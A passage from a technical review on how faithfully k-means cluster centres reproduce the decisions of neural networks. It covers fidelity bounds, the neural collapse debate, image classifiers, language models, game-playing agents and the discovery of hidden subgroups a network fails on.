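If every vector in the cluster is closer to the centre than r, the whole cluster lies inside one decision region, and the network gives every vector in the cluster the same output as the centre.

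Suppose the gull's activation vector (3, 1, 0), which scored 3.5 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", is a centre. The difference between the two classes' weights, (1, 0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 1, 1), is (1.5, −0.5, −2), which has length √6.5 ≈ 2.55. The centre is therefore 3.5 / 2.55 ≈ 1.37 from the boundary between the classes. A cluster of radius 1.2 around it would contain only vectors that the network classifies as waterbirds, but a cluster of radius 2 might also contain some landbirds.

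The same calculation can guarantee that the surrogate's answer on a new input matches the network's. In the two-entry bird example, the landbird centres (1, 1) and (1, 9) are both 2 from the network's boundary. The input (2, 2) is 1.41 from (1, 1), which is less than 2, so the network and the surrogate must agree on it. The input (4, 9) is 3 from (1, 9), which is more than 2, so agreement is not guaranteed, and the two disagree.

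There is also a link to φ, the total squared distance that k-means reduces. Let φ_k be the part of φ that belongs to centre k, and r_k the distance from this centre to the network's nearest boundary. Each vector in the cluster at a distance of r_k or more contributes at least r_k² to φ_k, so there can be at most φ_k / r_k² of them. If each centre takes the class that the network gives it, then

number of disagreements on the training vectors ≤ Σ_k φ_k / r_k².

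If φ is small compared with the squared distances to the boundaries, the surrogate must therefore have high fidelity on the vectors used for clustering. In the bird example, the class-wise centres give a bound of 2 + 0.08 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.58, so the surrogate can disagree with the network on at most two of the seven training vectors, and in fact it disagrees on none.

The bound is loose because it assumes that every deviation from the centre points straight at the boundary. The cluster around (4, 1) has a radius of 1 and is exactly 1 away from the boundary, so it narrowly fails the condition. However, its two members, (4, 0) and (4, 2), differ from the centre only in the second entry, which the classifier ignores. In 512 dimensions, a deviation in a random direction typically has only about 1/23 of its length along the direction that separates two given classes. A cluster can therefore be much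 wider than r and still lie almost entirely on one side of the boundary.

### Does collapse extend to new images?

Variability collapse is a statement about training images, and researchers have disagreed about how far it carries over to others.

In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argued that it does carry over. For two classes, they divide the spread within the classes by the squared distance between the class averages:

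V = (Var_1 + Var_2) / (2‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²),

where Var is the mean squared distance of a class's vectors from their average. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, and V fell during training both on the training images and on test images from the same classes. It was also lower on classes the network had never seen when training had covered more classes, although on most datasets it stayed well above its value for the training classes.

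Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, replied that a decrease in spread is not enough to count as collapse. By their definition, the spread must approach zero as training continues on a fixed set of images, whatever the size of that set. If every test vector converged to the average of its correct class, even a network trained on ten images would classify perfectly, which is implausible. They therefore also defined a weak form, in which test vectors converge to a few points but may converge to the wrong one.

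They measured the weak form by running k-means on the test vectors themselves. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the spread on the training images, relative to the distances between class averages, appeared to approach zero. On the test images, the spread did not approach zero in either form, and it remained substantial even around centres fitted to the test vectors. The test vectors did not collapse in their other datasets and architectures either. When they increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread fell on test images but rose on training images, because they measured it after a finite amount of training.

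Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, then dropped the claim that variability collapse itself carries over. They argue that a weaker kind of clustering does, in which vectors lie closer to their own class's average than to another's, if possible by some margin. The nearest-average rule can then make no errors even though V is above zero.

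Both sides therefore agree that spread on test images shrinks during training but does not vanish. A surrogate can still match the network despite this spread, because widely scattered test vectors can fall on the same side of both the surrogate's boundary and the network's. Even complete collapse would not make a network accurate. Hui and colleagues point out that a network can satisfy the weak form of collapse while its decisions on new images are random, so a surrogate built from its centres could have perfect fidelity and be useless as a classifier.

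### Ordinary training often stops short

Much of the theory assumes balanced classes, clean labels and very long training. Each assumption fails often in practice.

- **Imbalanced classes.** In simplified models of training, strong imbalance causes "minority collapse", in which the weight vectors of the rare classes crowd together. These classes are then no longer evenly spaced, and a boundary halfway between class averages need not be the network's own.
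- **Noisy labels.** If two nearly identical images have different labels, a network that memorises both has to pull their vectors apart. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, cite evidence that memorising noisy labels probably weakens collapse.
- **Short training.** A network that sees each image at most once is not trained to fit its training set, so its training vectors do not collapse. As Hui and colleagues note, such a network can be as accurate on new images as one trained for much longer.

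Even long training on clean, balanced data can fail to space the class averages evenly. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18 networks with ordinary cross-entropy and measured the effective rank of the class averages, which is roughly the number of directions over which they spread. If the averages were evenly spaced, it would be 9 for ten classes and 99 for a hundred. They measured 8.6 on CIFAR-10 but only 57.1 on CIFAR-100, even on the training images.

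They attribute this to the freedom to rescale activations and weights. Training can reduce cross-entropy by making the scores larger without improving the angles between classes. When they fixed the length of both activations and weights at 1 and used their own loss functions, the effective rank on CIFAR-100 reached 99.0. A surrogate with one centre per class should suit a network trained this way, but most networks that people want to explain were trained in the ordinary way.

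The same paper has evidence that class averages can work well without full collapse. In supervised contrastive learning, an encoder learns to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. People then usually train a linear classifier on its features. Koromilas and colleagues used the class averages as the classifier's weights instead of training them. Accuracy was the same on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and rose from 84.8 to 86.8 per cent on ImageNet-100. The effective rank on CIFAR-100 was about 67, below the 99 expected under full collapse. These results measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

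Incomplete collapse also helps when each class has several centres, because fully collapsed classes would have no subgroups to find.

### Language models

The last layer of a language model is also a linear classifier. Its classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words that could come next. Wu and Papyan looked for neural collapse in 230 small language models that they trained on simple children's stories.

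None of the usual conditions hold here. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, while the activation vectors have between 64 and 1,024 entries. Classes cannot be evenly spaced in the strict sense when they outnumber the dimensions by more than one. Some tokens are also far more frequent than others. The labels are ambiguous, since over half the sequences in the data begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only about three quarters of these. Training lasted at most ten epochs.

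Some parts of collapse still developed. In larger models and with more training, the vectors for contexts that precede the same token were more tightly grouped, and the token averages spread more uniformly over a sphere. But the weights did not align with the averages as the models grew, so the derivation above does not apply to these models.

The network's choice and the nearest average nevertheless agreed far more often than chance, and agreement generally rose with model size and training. Beating chance is a weak test, because two rules that picked tokens uniformly at random would agree in only about 0.003 per cent of cases. A comparison of 21 models that differed only in the random order of their training data is more informative. The models with higher agreement tended to predict new text better, and agreement accounted for about half of the variation in loss.

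A surrogate that gives each centre one class needs at least one centre for every class it can output, regardless of the geometry. To output all 29,233 tokens, it therefore needs at least 29,233 centres, which is far too many for a person to inspect. At a width of 1,024, these centres contain about 30 million numbers, as many as the linear classifier they replace. A few centres can be enough only when the decision has few possible outcomes, as in the two-class text tasks on which Ben-Shaul and Dekel tested BERT.

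## How closely do the centres match the network in experiments?

Most experiments with cluster centres report how often the surrogate is right, and only a few report how often it agrees with the network. Accuracy nevertheless sets limits on fidelity. If the network is right on a share a of the test images and the surrogate on a share b, then the fidelity F satisfies

a + b − 1 ≤ F ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

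Fidelity is lowest when the network and the surrogate never misclassify the same image, and highest when they share as many mistakes as their accuracies allow. If each is 90 per cent accurate, the lower limit is 80 per cent. The limits move closer together as accuracy rises, and if the network makes no mistakes, fidelity equals the surrogate's accuracy.

### Replacing the linear classifier

Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx, which replaces the linear classifier with a nearest-centre rule, using a ResNet34 on seven image datasets. They judged how well KMEx preserves the network's predictions by comparing the accuracies of KMEx and the network, averaged over five runs. The last column of the table shows the range of fidelity that these accuracies allow.

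| Dataset | Network accuracy (%) | KMEx accuracy (%) | Possible fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8–100 |
| CelebA (male or female) | 98.5 | 98.3 | 96.8–99.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6 | 92.4 | 85.0–99.8 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.4 | 92.3 | 84.7–99.9 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 83.7–99.9 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5 | 86.6 | 73.1–99.9 |
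| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 85.6 | 85.3 | 70.9–99.7 |

KMEx's accuracy was always within 0.3 percentage points of the network's. On MNIST and CelebA, this is enough to establish high fidelity. On CIFAR-10, the same result could occur even if KMEx disagreed with the network on 29 per cent of the images. That much disagreement is unlikely, because the models share an encoder and both will misclassify an image whose activation vector lies deep among those of the wrong class. But we can't tell from the accuracies whether the models agree on closer to 90 or 99 per cent of the images.

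The paper also compares KMEx with three prototype networks, ProtoPNet, ProtoVAE and FLINT, which learn their encoder and prototypes together. KMEx was more accurate than all three on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, where it led the best of them by 3.8 points. ProtoPNet was more accurate than KMEx on SVHN (94.4 per cent) and QuickDraw (87.8 per cent). But this extra accuracy doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing ResNet34, because ProtoPNet is a different network with its own encoder.

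Gautam and colleagues also counted unused prototypes, those that are not the most similar prototype for any training image. On average, 61 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes were unused on MNIST and 70 per cent (about 28 of 40) on CelebA. ProtoVAE used all of its prototypes on MNIST but left 64 per cent unused on STL-10. KMEx had no unused prototypes on any dataset. This is almost guaranteed, because each centre is the average of real training vectors and would go unused only if every one of those vectors lay closer to a centre of another class. The measure can also understate how many prototypes ProtoPNet uses, because its final layer adds up the similarities to all prototypes, so one that is never the most similar can still affect the scores.

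### Do the two models use the same pixels?

A further test in the same paper compares relevance maps, the heatmaps that layer-wise relevance propagation produces for each model. Gautam and colleagues rescaled each map so that its values add up to 1, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the surrogate's map e and the network's map e_net:

D = Σ_p e(p) log[e(p) / e_net(p)],

where the sum runs over all pixels p. D is zero only if the maps are identical. Averaged over 100 images per dataset, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 for KMEx and from 0.75 to 4.79 for ProtoPNet.

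The similarity of the maps is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the shared encoder makes it likely whatever the centres are like. Relevance passes back through the same layers with the same weights, and only the last step differs. Gautam and colleagues say they expected the result for this reason. ProtoPNet's maps come from a different encoder, so the comparison mainly separates models that share the network's encoder from models that don't. One could test whether the centres matter by putting deliberately misplaced centres on the same encoder and checking whether the maps then differ more from the network's.

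The robustness test has the same problem. It replaces pixels with white noise, least relevant first, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The area under the resulting curve was nearly the same for KMEx and the network on most datasets. The largest difference was on CelebA, where the area was 0.616 for KMEx and 0.671 for the network.

### Centres, weights and earlier layers

Boubekki and Clemmensen repeated the accuracy comparison and added CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They also tried two versions that cluster other activations.

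| Model | MNIST test accuracy (%) | STL-10 test accuracy (%) | CUB-200 test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet34 | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| KMEx | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Last block, before averaging (B4) | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Last three blocks (B234) | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |

On the bird photographs, KMEx loses half a point of accuracy, but its fidelity on the test images could be anywhere from 57.7 to 99.5 per cent. Both models classify practically all of the training images correctly, so they must also agree on practically all of them. A useful measure of fidelity here therefore requires new images.

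KMEx does this well even though its centres point in quite different directions from the weights they replace. In the paper's cosine similarity measurements, the centres are much closer than the weights to the activation vectors of their own class. They are also closer to those of other classes, with an average similarity between 0.32 and 0.47 for single k-means centres and between −0.05 and 0 for the weights. A weight vector mostly captures what distinguishes a class from the rest, whereas a centre also includes what the classes have in common. This common part does not change the predicted class, provided the constants are right.

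Closeness to the data and agreement with the network are therefore separate properties. The original weights, treated as prototypes, agree with the network on every image because they are part of it, but they represent typical cases poorly. High cosines are not enough either, since ProtoPNet's prototypes had a cosine of 0.98 with their own class on the bird photographs and 0.97 with all the other classes.

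The two further versions, B4 and B234, use positions in the image. A ResNet34 computes a vector for each region of the photograph and averages these to get the activation vector. B4 clusters the regional vectors before this averaging, assigns each region to its nearest centre and predicts the class with the most regions. B234 extends each regional vector with activations from the two preceding blocks of layers, which gives more detailed maps of the image but much lower accuracy on the birds. B234 is right on 52.8 per cent of the test images and the network on 79.1 per cent, so they must disagree on at least 26.3 per cent. On the training images, where the network is almost always right, B234's fidelity is about 85.5 per cent.

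Boubekki and Clemmensen attribute the loss to a less distinct class signal in the shallower layers, which is plausible because many species share colours and textures. Their formula for combining the blocks may add to the problem, because it scales each block's vector to a length of 1 divided by its number of channels. The three blocks of a ResNet34 have 128, 256 and 512 channels, so the earliest block's vectors are four times as long as the last block's and have 16 times the weight in squared distances. A different weighting might recover some of the accuracy without removing the shallower layers.

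### Direct measurements of fidelity

Liu and Arık made an early attempt to measure agreement itself. They clustered activations from four layers of a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, using 15 clusters per layer and a learned compression to 20 dimensions. Their surrogate model averaged the predictions from the four layers. It agreed with the network on every training image. On the test images, the network classified 86.9 per cent correctly and the surrogate 84.5 per cent, and the two agreed on 92.3 per cent. They therefore disagreed on 7.7 per cent of the test images, about three times the 2.4-point gap in accuracy.

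These three numbers also show roughly where the disagreements were. Let p be the percentage of images that only the network got right, q the percentage that only the surrogate got right, and r the percentage that both got wrong in different ways. Then

p + q + r = 7.7 and p − q = 2.4.

None of these can be negative, so q + r, the disagreement on images the network got wrong, must be between 2.6 and 5.3. The network was wrong on 13.1 per cent of the images. The surrogate therefore reproduced only 60 to 80 per cent of the network's mistakes, compared with 94 to 97 per cent of its correct answers.

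Fidelity was much lower on a harder task. Liu and Arık tested a network on CIFAR-100, whose 100 kinds of object they merged into 20 coarse classes. The network classified 59 per cent of the images correctly. The surrogate classified 51 per cent correctly and agreed with the network on 61 per cent. By the same calculation, it reproduced between 24 and 62 per cent of the network's mistakes.

Neither result tests the penultimate layer's centres alone, because the surrogate gives equal weight to early layers that have little to do with class. For instance, one cluster in the earliest layer contained both a cat and a frog with similar outlines and greyish-green colours.

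Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, measured fidelity on a network that classifies people in CelebA portraits as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. The network was right on 87 per cent of test images. They ran k-means at several layers, without using labels, and recorded each image's sequence of clusters, which they call its path. They then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict the network's output from the path.

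| What the random forest receives | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 clusters at the final layer, nothing else | 71 |
| Clusters at the earlier layers only | 78 |
| Earlier layers and 5 final clusters | 81 |
| Earlier layers and 10 final clusters | 88 |
| Earlier layers and 15 final clusters | about 90 |

The last layer clustered in this experiment is the output itself, the list of class scores. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, but five clusters of these lists recover that answer only 71 per cent of the time, because k-means groups the lists by distance across all the scores rather than by which score is highest.

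Suppose four images have the scores (1, 0), (0, 1), (9, 8) and (8, 9) for two classes. With k = 2, k-means puts the two low-scoring images in one cluster and the two high-scoring images in the other. Each cluster then contains one image from each class, so predictions based on the clusters can match the network's answer at best half the time. More clusters solve this by splitting the mixed groups, which fits the rise in fidelity when the number of final clusters increases from 5 to 15.

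The model that reaches 90 per cent is also somewhat less compact. Tripling the number of final clusters triples the number of possible paths, and anyone who wants to know how a path leads to an answer has to consult the random forest, which is much harder to follow than a nearest-centre rule. The percentages should also be compared with those of a model that always gives the network's most frequent answer. Because some hair colours are more common than others, that model would do better than the 20 per cent expected from a uniform guess among five.

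*PathFinder*, by Kroeger and Bindschaedler, builds on a method by İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022). *PathFinder* clusters each hidden layer and draws the flow of images between clusters as a diagram of bands. In their network for handwritten digits, Kroeger and Bindschaedler divided the activation vectors of the 100-unit penultimate layer into 15 clusters. One of these received over 97 per cent of all zeros, which came from four clusters in the previous layer that matched four ways of writing a zero.

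This percentage measures coverage rather than fidelity, because it does not count the other digits in the same cluster. The cluster of zeros also held a few images that the network classified as sixes. İrsoy and Alpaydın used small groups like this to find unusual images.

Another experiment used 20 clusters in the penultimate layer of a CelebA network that answers 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person wears a hat. If each cluster gave one fixed set of answers, the clusters could express at most 20 combinations, too few to reproduce the network's full output for any varied set of faces. The clusters can still help with one question at a time.

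The number of paths grows quickly in larger models. In a vision transformer that distinguishes 1,000 classes, Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered only four layers and still found 28,712 different paths. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47 per cent of the images.

### Agents that play games

Networks that play video games are a harder test because each decision affects what the network sees next. A deep Q-network uses the latest screen frames to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In the basic design, a linear layer computes these estimates from the last hidden layer, so one can treat the actions as classes and cluster the activation vectors as before.

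Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, did this for agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded 120,000 game states per game, each with 512 activations from the last hidden layer. They then compressed these vectors to two coordinates with t-SNE, a method for drawing maps of complicated data, and added the network's own estimate of future reward as a third. On these three numbers they ran a version of k-means that takes time into account. It assigns the state at time t to the centre μ that minimises

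Σ ‖x_s − μ‖², with s running from t − w to t + w,

so that moments close together in a game tend to fall in the same cluster. The result was a small decision process with 15 to 25 clusters as its states. Its actions are "skills", each of which takes the agent from one cluster to another.

The clusters often made sense as stages of a game. In Breakout, the agent first digs a tunnel through one side of the brick wall and then keeps the ball above the wall. Three clusters covered the digging, and the agent left them only after finishing the tunnel.

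To measure how well the small model matches the agent, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) define a value error in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*. It compares the average reward estimate in each cluster with the value calculated from the small model's rewards and transitions. Zahavy and colleagues report that the two were very similar. However, they had selected the model partly for its low value error and had used the reward estimates in the clustering, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. They also found that, in most clusters, the agent tended to earn more reward in games where it more often made the move the small model recommended.

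In a more practical test, they used the model to recognise games that were going badly. They built it from 100 games and stopped each of 60 new games once its transitions looked more like those of low-scoring games than of high-scoring ones. The games they did not stop scored 36 per cent above the overall average in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pacman. The clusters therefore help predict how well the agent will do. But none of these tests measures how often the model and the agent choose the same action, and the model cannot be tested this way as it stands, because it does not specify which buttons the agent presses within a skill.

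Later work compared actions and rewards more directly. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced PW-Net, a wrapper that keeps a trained agent's encoder and bases its actions on similarity to prototypes. For each prototype, PW-Net passes the activation vector through a separate trained linear layer, called a projection, before measuring similarity. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, selected prototypes automatically for this wrapper, also tested k-means centres computed within each action, and measured the average reward.

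| Task | Original agent | k-means centres | Automatically selected prototypes in PW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 12.07 | −19.47 | 14.96 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | −423.41 | 218.01 |
| Car Racing | 219.56 | −1.56 | 220.91 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.32 | −105.68 | 312.10 |

The k-means centres failed badly in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. Vamshi and Yang state that the methods differed only in how they chose their prototypes, which would mean the centres themselves caused the failure. But in two other tasks, Acrobot and Humanoid Standup, PW-Net performed as well as the agent using only the average activation vector of each action, which is what k-means gives with one centre per action. It seems more likely that the k-means version failed because it lacked trained projections, though the description is unclear on whether it had them.

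If so, the reward depends mostly on the projections. They can stretch the directions that matter for an action, shrink the others, and even make up for a badly placed prototype. That would explain why prototypes chosen by people, by an algorithm or by simple averaging all led to about the same reward. It would also mean that a high reward is weak evidence that the agent's decisions depend on anything the prototypes show.

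Reward is a poor measure of fidelity. In *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023) used k-means centres only as starting points for prototypes that they then trained. In Pong, their model scored 13.03, more than the agent's 11.94, but chose the agent's action only 88 per cent of the time. PW-Net agreed slightly more often, at 89 per cent, but scored only 10.72. One reason may be that Pong's six actions amount to moving up or down, so some disagreements make no difference. In Car Racing, two other versions received the same reward of 112, but one had about 120 times the squared error of the other.

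*ProtoX* (2022) measured fidelity on 10,000 states per game and found 95 per cent in Pong, 96 in Seaquest, and 93 and 95 in two levels of Super Mario Bros. It needed 12 to 42 prototypes, which it learned by training rather than k-means. Since an agent often repeats its last action, the paper also tests the moments when the action changes. At those moments, fidelity was 84 per cent in Pong, 87 in Seaquest, 89 in one Mario level and 94 in the other, where it was about the same as overall.

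ProtoX trains its own encoder on the game frames and learns to imitate the agent's actions, without using the agent's activations. A model can therefore reach 95 per cent fidelity while sharing none of the agent's internal computation.

### Why fidelity varies so much

Part of the difference between these results comes from whether the clustering uses classes. In the example with the scores (1, 0), (0, 1), (9, 8) and (8, 9), pooled clustering with two centres recovered half of the answers. If we cluster the scores for each answer separately, the centres are (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the nearest-centre rule gets all four right. KMEx clusters each class separately in this way, but Cluster Paths and Liu and Arık's method do not, so those two need more clusters, more layers or a random forest to separate images that k-means has put together.

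But the failed centres in the game experiments also came from clustering each action separately, and the problem there probably lies in the activation vectors. Training an image classifier pushes the classes apart, so a slightly misplaced boundary does little harm. A Q-network, such as the Pong agent, learns to estimate future reward, and two actions can have almost the same estimate in most states. The vectors may then differ much more between good and bad situations than between actions. Zahavy and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers. Surfacing refills the submarine's air if it has a diver on board but loses a life if it doesn't, and only a few pixels show which is the case. States that call for different actions can therefore lie close together, and a small shift of the boundary there changes many decisions.

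In games, the effects of disagreeing with the agent also build up. A surrogate that departs from the agent's choice in 5 per cent of steps, independently each time, has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps without a departure. Some departures are harmless, but others lead to states that the agent would never have reached. There may be no suitable centre for these states, and the fidelity measured on the agent's own games does not apply to them.

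For image classifiers, the centres and the network probably disagree mostly near the decision boundaries, where the network also makes many of its mistakes. This would explain why fidelity in Liu and Arık's experiments fell along with the network's accuracy, and why their CIFAR-10 surrogate matched the network's correct answers so much better than its wrong ones. Average fidelity can therefore be high even when agreement is poor on the images the network gets wrong, which are the ones someone investigating its failures would want to understand. Researchers could check for this by computing fidelity separately for the network's correct and incorrect answers, using predictions they already have.

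## What do the centres reveal beyond the class labels?

The images a network gets wrong often have something in common that their labels don't record, such as an unusual background. If the network separates these images from others with the same label, they can form their own cluster, and its centre can be used to find them.

### How one class can hold several clusters

In the two-entry bird example, the landbird centres are (1, 1) and (1, 9), and the network's scores don't depend on the second entry. Moving both groups to the same point by changing only that entry would leave every score unchanged, along with any training loss that depends only on the scores. Such a loss therefore favours neither separating the groups nor merging them. To merge them, the network would have to discard every visible difference between, say, a sparrow on a branch and an ostrich on a plain.

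When a network is more accurate on one subgroup than on another, the two must differ in activation space, because the output depends only on the activation vector h (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020, *No Subclass Left Behind*). Suppose a network misclassifies 40 per cent of the waterbirds on land and 5 per cent of those on water. The region of activation space where the network outputs "landbird" then contains 40 per cent of the first group's vectors and 5 per cent of the second's. The larger the gap in accuracy, the easier it is to separate the groups.

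Groups can also stay apart without any gap in accuracy. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, prove this for a small network with one hidden layer. Its inputs come from four well-separated groups, two with the label +1 and two with −1. The output is the sum of the hidden activations σ(w_r · x), where σ(z) = z³/3 for small z, and each training step changes the weights of hidden unit r by

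Δw_r = (η / 2n) Σ_i y_i (w_r · x_i)² x_i,

where η is the step size, n the number of inputs and y_i the label. An input with the label +1 therefore pulls the weights towards itself, and the pull grows with the square of the unit's current response w_r · x_i.

Suppose a unit's random starting weights give responses of 0.2 to group A and −0.2 to group B, and both groups have the label +1. Training raises both responses, but the response to A rises faster as it grows, while the response to B rises more slowly as it approaches zero. If we ignore noise, the response to B is still about −0.11 when the response to A reaches 1. The unit's activations are then 0.33 for A and almost 0 for B. Other units start with a higher response to B, so the two groups end up with different activation vectors.

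The theorem holds only when the number of input dimensions is much larger than the cube of the number of training samples, so 100 samples would need well over a million dimensions. The proof also covers training only while the responses are still small. The theorem explains how groups can stay apart, but it doesn't guarantee that they will in a ResNet.

Another theoretical paper, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), gives a reason to expect weaker subclass features when the labels are coarse. In its model, training on subclass labels, unlike training on coarse ones, makes the units for subclass features grow about as fast as those for features of the whole class, because both kinds of feature appear about equally often within a subclass.

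### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on real images by removing known class distinctions from the training labels. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels for about 350 epochs, continuing long after it classified every training image correctly. By the usual measures, the network had reached neural collapse, and its activation vectors formed five tight groups.

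The paper also reports the average squared distance between activation vectors for each pair of original classes. Early in training, the vectors clustered by original class. The clusters of merged classes moved together later, but even at the end of training, the vectors for two dogs were closer on average than those for a dog and an aeroplane. Some of this structure remained after 1,000 epochs.

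To find out how much information about the original classes remained, they did the following:

1. Within each merged class, compress the training activation vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Run k-means with two clusters on the compressed vectors, which gives ten reconstructed labels in total.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the uncompressed activation vectors to predict the reconstructed labels. This is known as a linear probe.
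4. Test it on the original ten-class test set. Since the clusters have no names, try every way of matching them to classes and keep the best.

The probe classified over 93 per cent of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the clusters had been unrelated to the original classes, it would have got only about half the images right. Apart from the matching in the last step, the procedure used only one fact about the original classes, that each merged class contained two of them.

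Yang and colleagues ran k-means after t-SNE, so k-means on the raw activation vectors might not find the same groups. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together and can turn a narrow gap into a wide one. The probe shows that a linear classifier can separate the groups in the raw activation space, but k-means can still split the vectors along another direction in which they vary more, as it did with the four pairs of class scores in the discussion of Cluster Paths.

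The effect also depends on how different the merged classes are. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 coarse classes of CIFAR-100, such as "aquatic mammals", a t-SNE plot showed bicycles mixed with motorcycles but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. The original classes separated much better when the researchers had merged them at random, presumably because random groups contain fewer similar classes. Clustering is therefore most likely to miss the subgroups that people would find hardest to tell apart.

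The result also depends on the architecture. A DenseNet gave results similar to the ResNet's, but a VGG network did not separate the original classes within a merged class, even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

Within-class structure also appears in *BioCLIP 2* (2025), a model that learns to match images of organisms with their taxonomic names. It represents variation within a species along directions at right angles to the differences between species. K-means would take those directions into account, even though a classifier that only separates species could ignore them.

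### Finding the groups a network fails on

Sohoni and colleagues used clustering to look for subgroups with poor accuracy. Their method, GEORGE, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the class labels in the ordinary way.
2. Compress its penultimate-layer activation vectors and cluster each class separately.
3. Train a new network to minimise the average loss of whichever cluster currently has the highest, instead of the average over all images.

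They began with k-means and similar standard methods but found from plots that these often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, because a small group contributes little to φ, the total squared distance. Suppose 980 activation vectors are spread evenly along a line of length 4, and 20 identical ones lie at a distance of 4 from the middle of the line, at right angles to it. Giving the 20 their own centre leaves φ at about 1,310. Cutting the line in half and adding the 20 to one of the halves lowers φ to about 650, so the best k-means solution with two centres hides the small group. With three centres, the best solution isolates it.

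For this reason, Sohoni and colleagues split each cluster into five and kept the pieces that had a better silhouette score and were not too small. Instead of k-means, they mostly used Gaussian mixtures, which describe each cluster by a bell-shaped distribution and let clusters differ in size and shape.

They tested GEORGE on four datasets:

- **Waterbirds**: waterbirds and landbirds, with 95 per cent of each kind on the matching background.
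- **U-MNIST**: handwritten digits below 5 against the rest, with 95 per cent of the eights removed.
- **CelebA**: blond against not blond, where only 6 per cent of the blond people are men.
- **ISIC**: benign against malignant skin lesions, where 48 per cent of the benign images contain a coloured patch.

The next table gives accuracy on the worst subgroup for three of them. The last column is for networks trained with the true subgroup labels. Its Waterbirds figure is the one listed in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026).

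| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | GEORGE (%) | True subgroup labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| U-MNIST | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |

GEORGE reduced overall accuracy slightly, for example from 97.3 to 95.7 per cent on Waterbirds. The gain of up to 22 points reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different way of choosing when to stop training. When rare subgroups were more common in the validation images, GEORGE reached 83.3 per cent on the worst Waterbirds subgroup, compared with 60.7 for ordinary training.

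These gains don't necessarily mean that the clusters matched the subgroups. Sohoni and colleagues measured the match by precision (the share of a cluster that belongs to the subgroup) and recall (the share of the subgroup that falls into the cluster). The table shows the precision and recall that every trial reached, except for the eights, where 80 per cent of trials reached them, and the biopsied lesions, where 70 per cent did.

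| Subgroup | Input to the clustering | Share of its class (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | compressed activations | 1.2 | 54 | 74 |
| Lesions without a patch | compressed activations | 48 | 99 | 59 |
| Lesions that needed a biopsy | compressed activations | 23 | 77 | 92 |
| Waterbirds on land | distance to the boundary | 5 | 19 | 91 |
| Landbirds on water | distance to the boundary | 5 | 33 | 93 |
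| Blond men | distance to the boundary | 6 | 14 | 88 |

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the clustering used a single number per image, the position of its activation vector along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Clustering this number amounts to picking out the images that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong, as the paper points out. This works as a rough method because the rare subgroups contain so many of the errors. But with a precision of 19 per cent, about four in five images in the cluster are not waterbirds on land, and someone looking at a sample of the cluster could easily miss the problem.

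The skin lesions are better evidence that activation vectors contain hidden groups. Sohoni and colleagues compressed the activation vectors of the lesion images to two dimensions with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. Images with and without patches almost always fell into different clusters. In 70 per cent of trials, the images without patches split further, and one of these clusters consisted mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy. The researchers identified this group only afterwards, from the image records.

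This group also raises the network's overall score. The network's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one, was 0.957 overall. It fell to 0.922 against benign images without patches and to 0.875 against benign lesions that had needed a biopsy. Retraining with GEORGE did not help, and neither did retraining with the true subgroup labels, so the biopsied lesions may simply be harder to classify. The clusters were still useful for showing that the overall figure was too optimistic.

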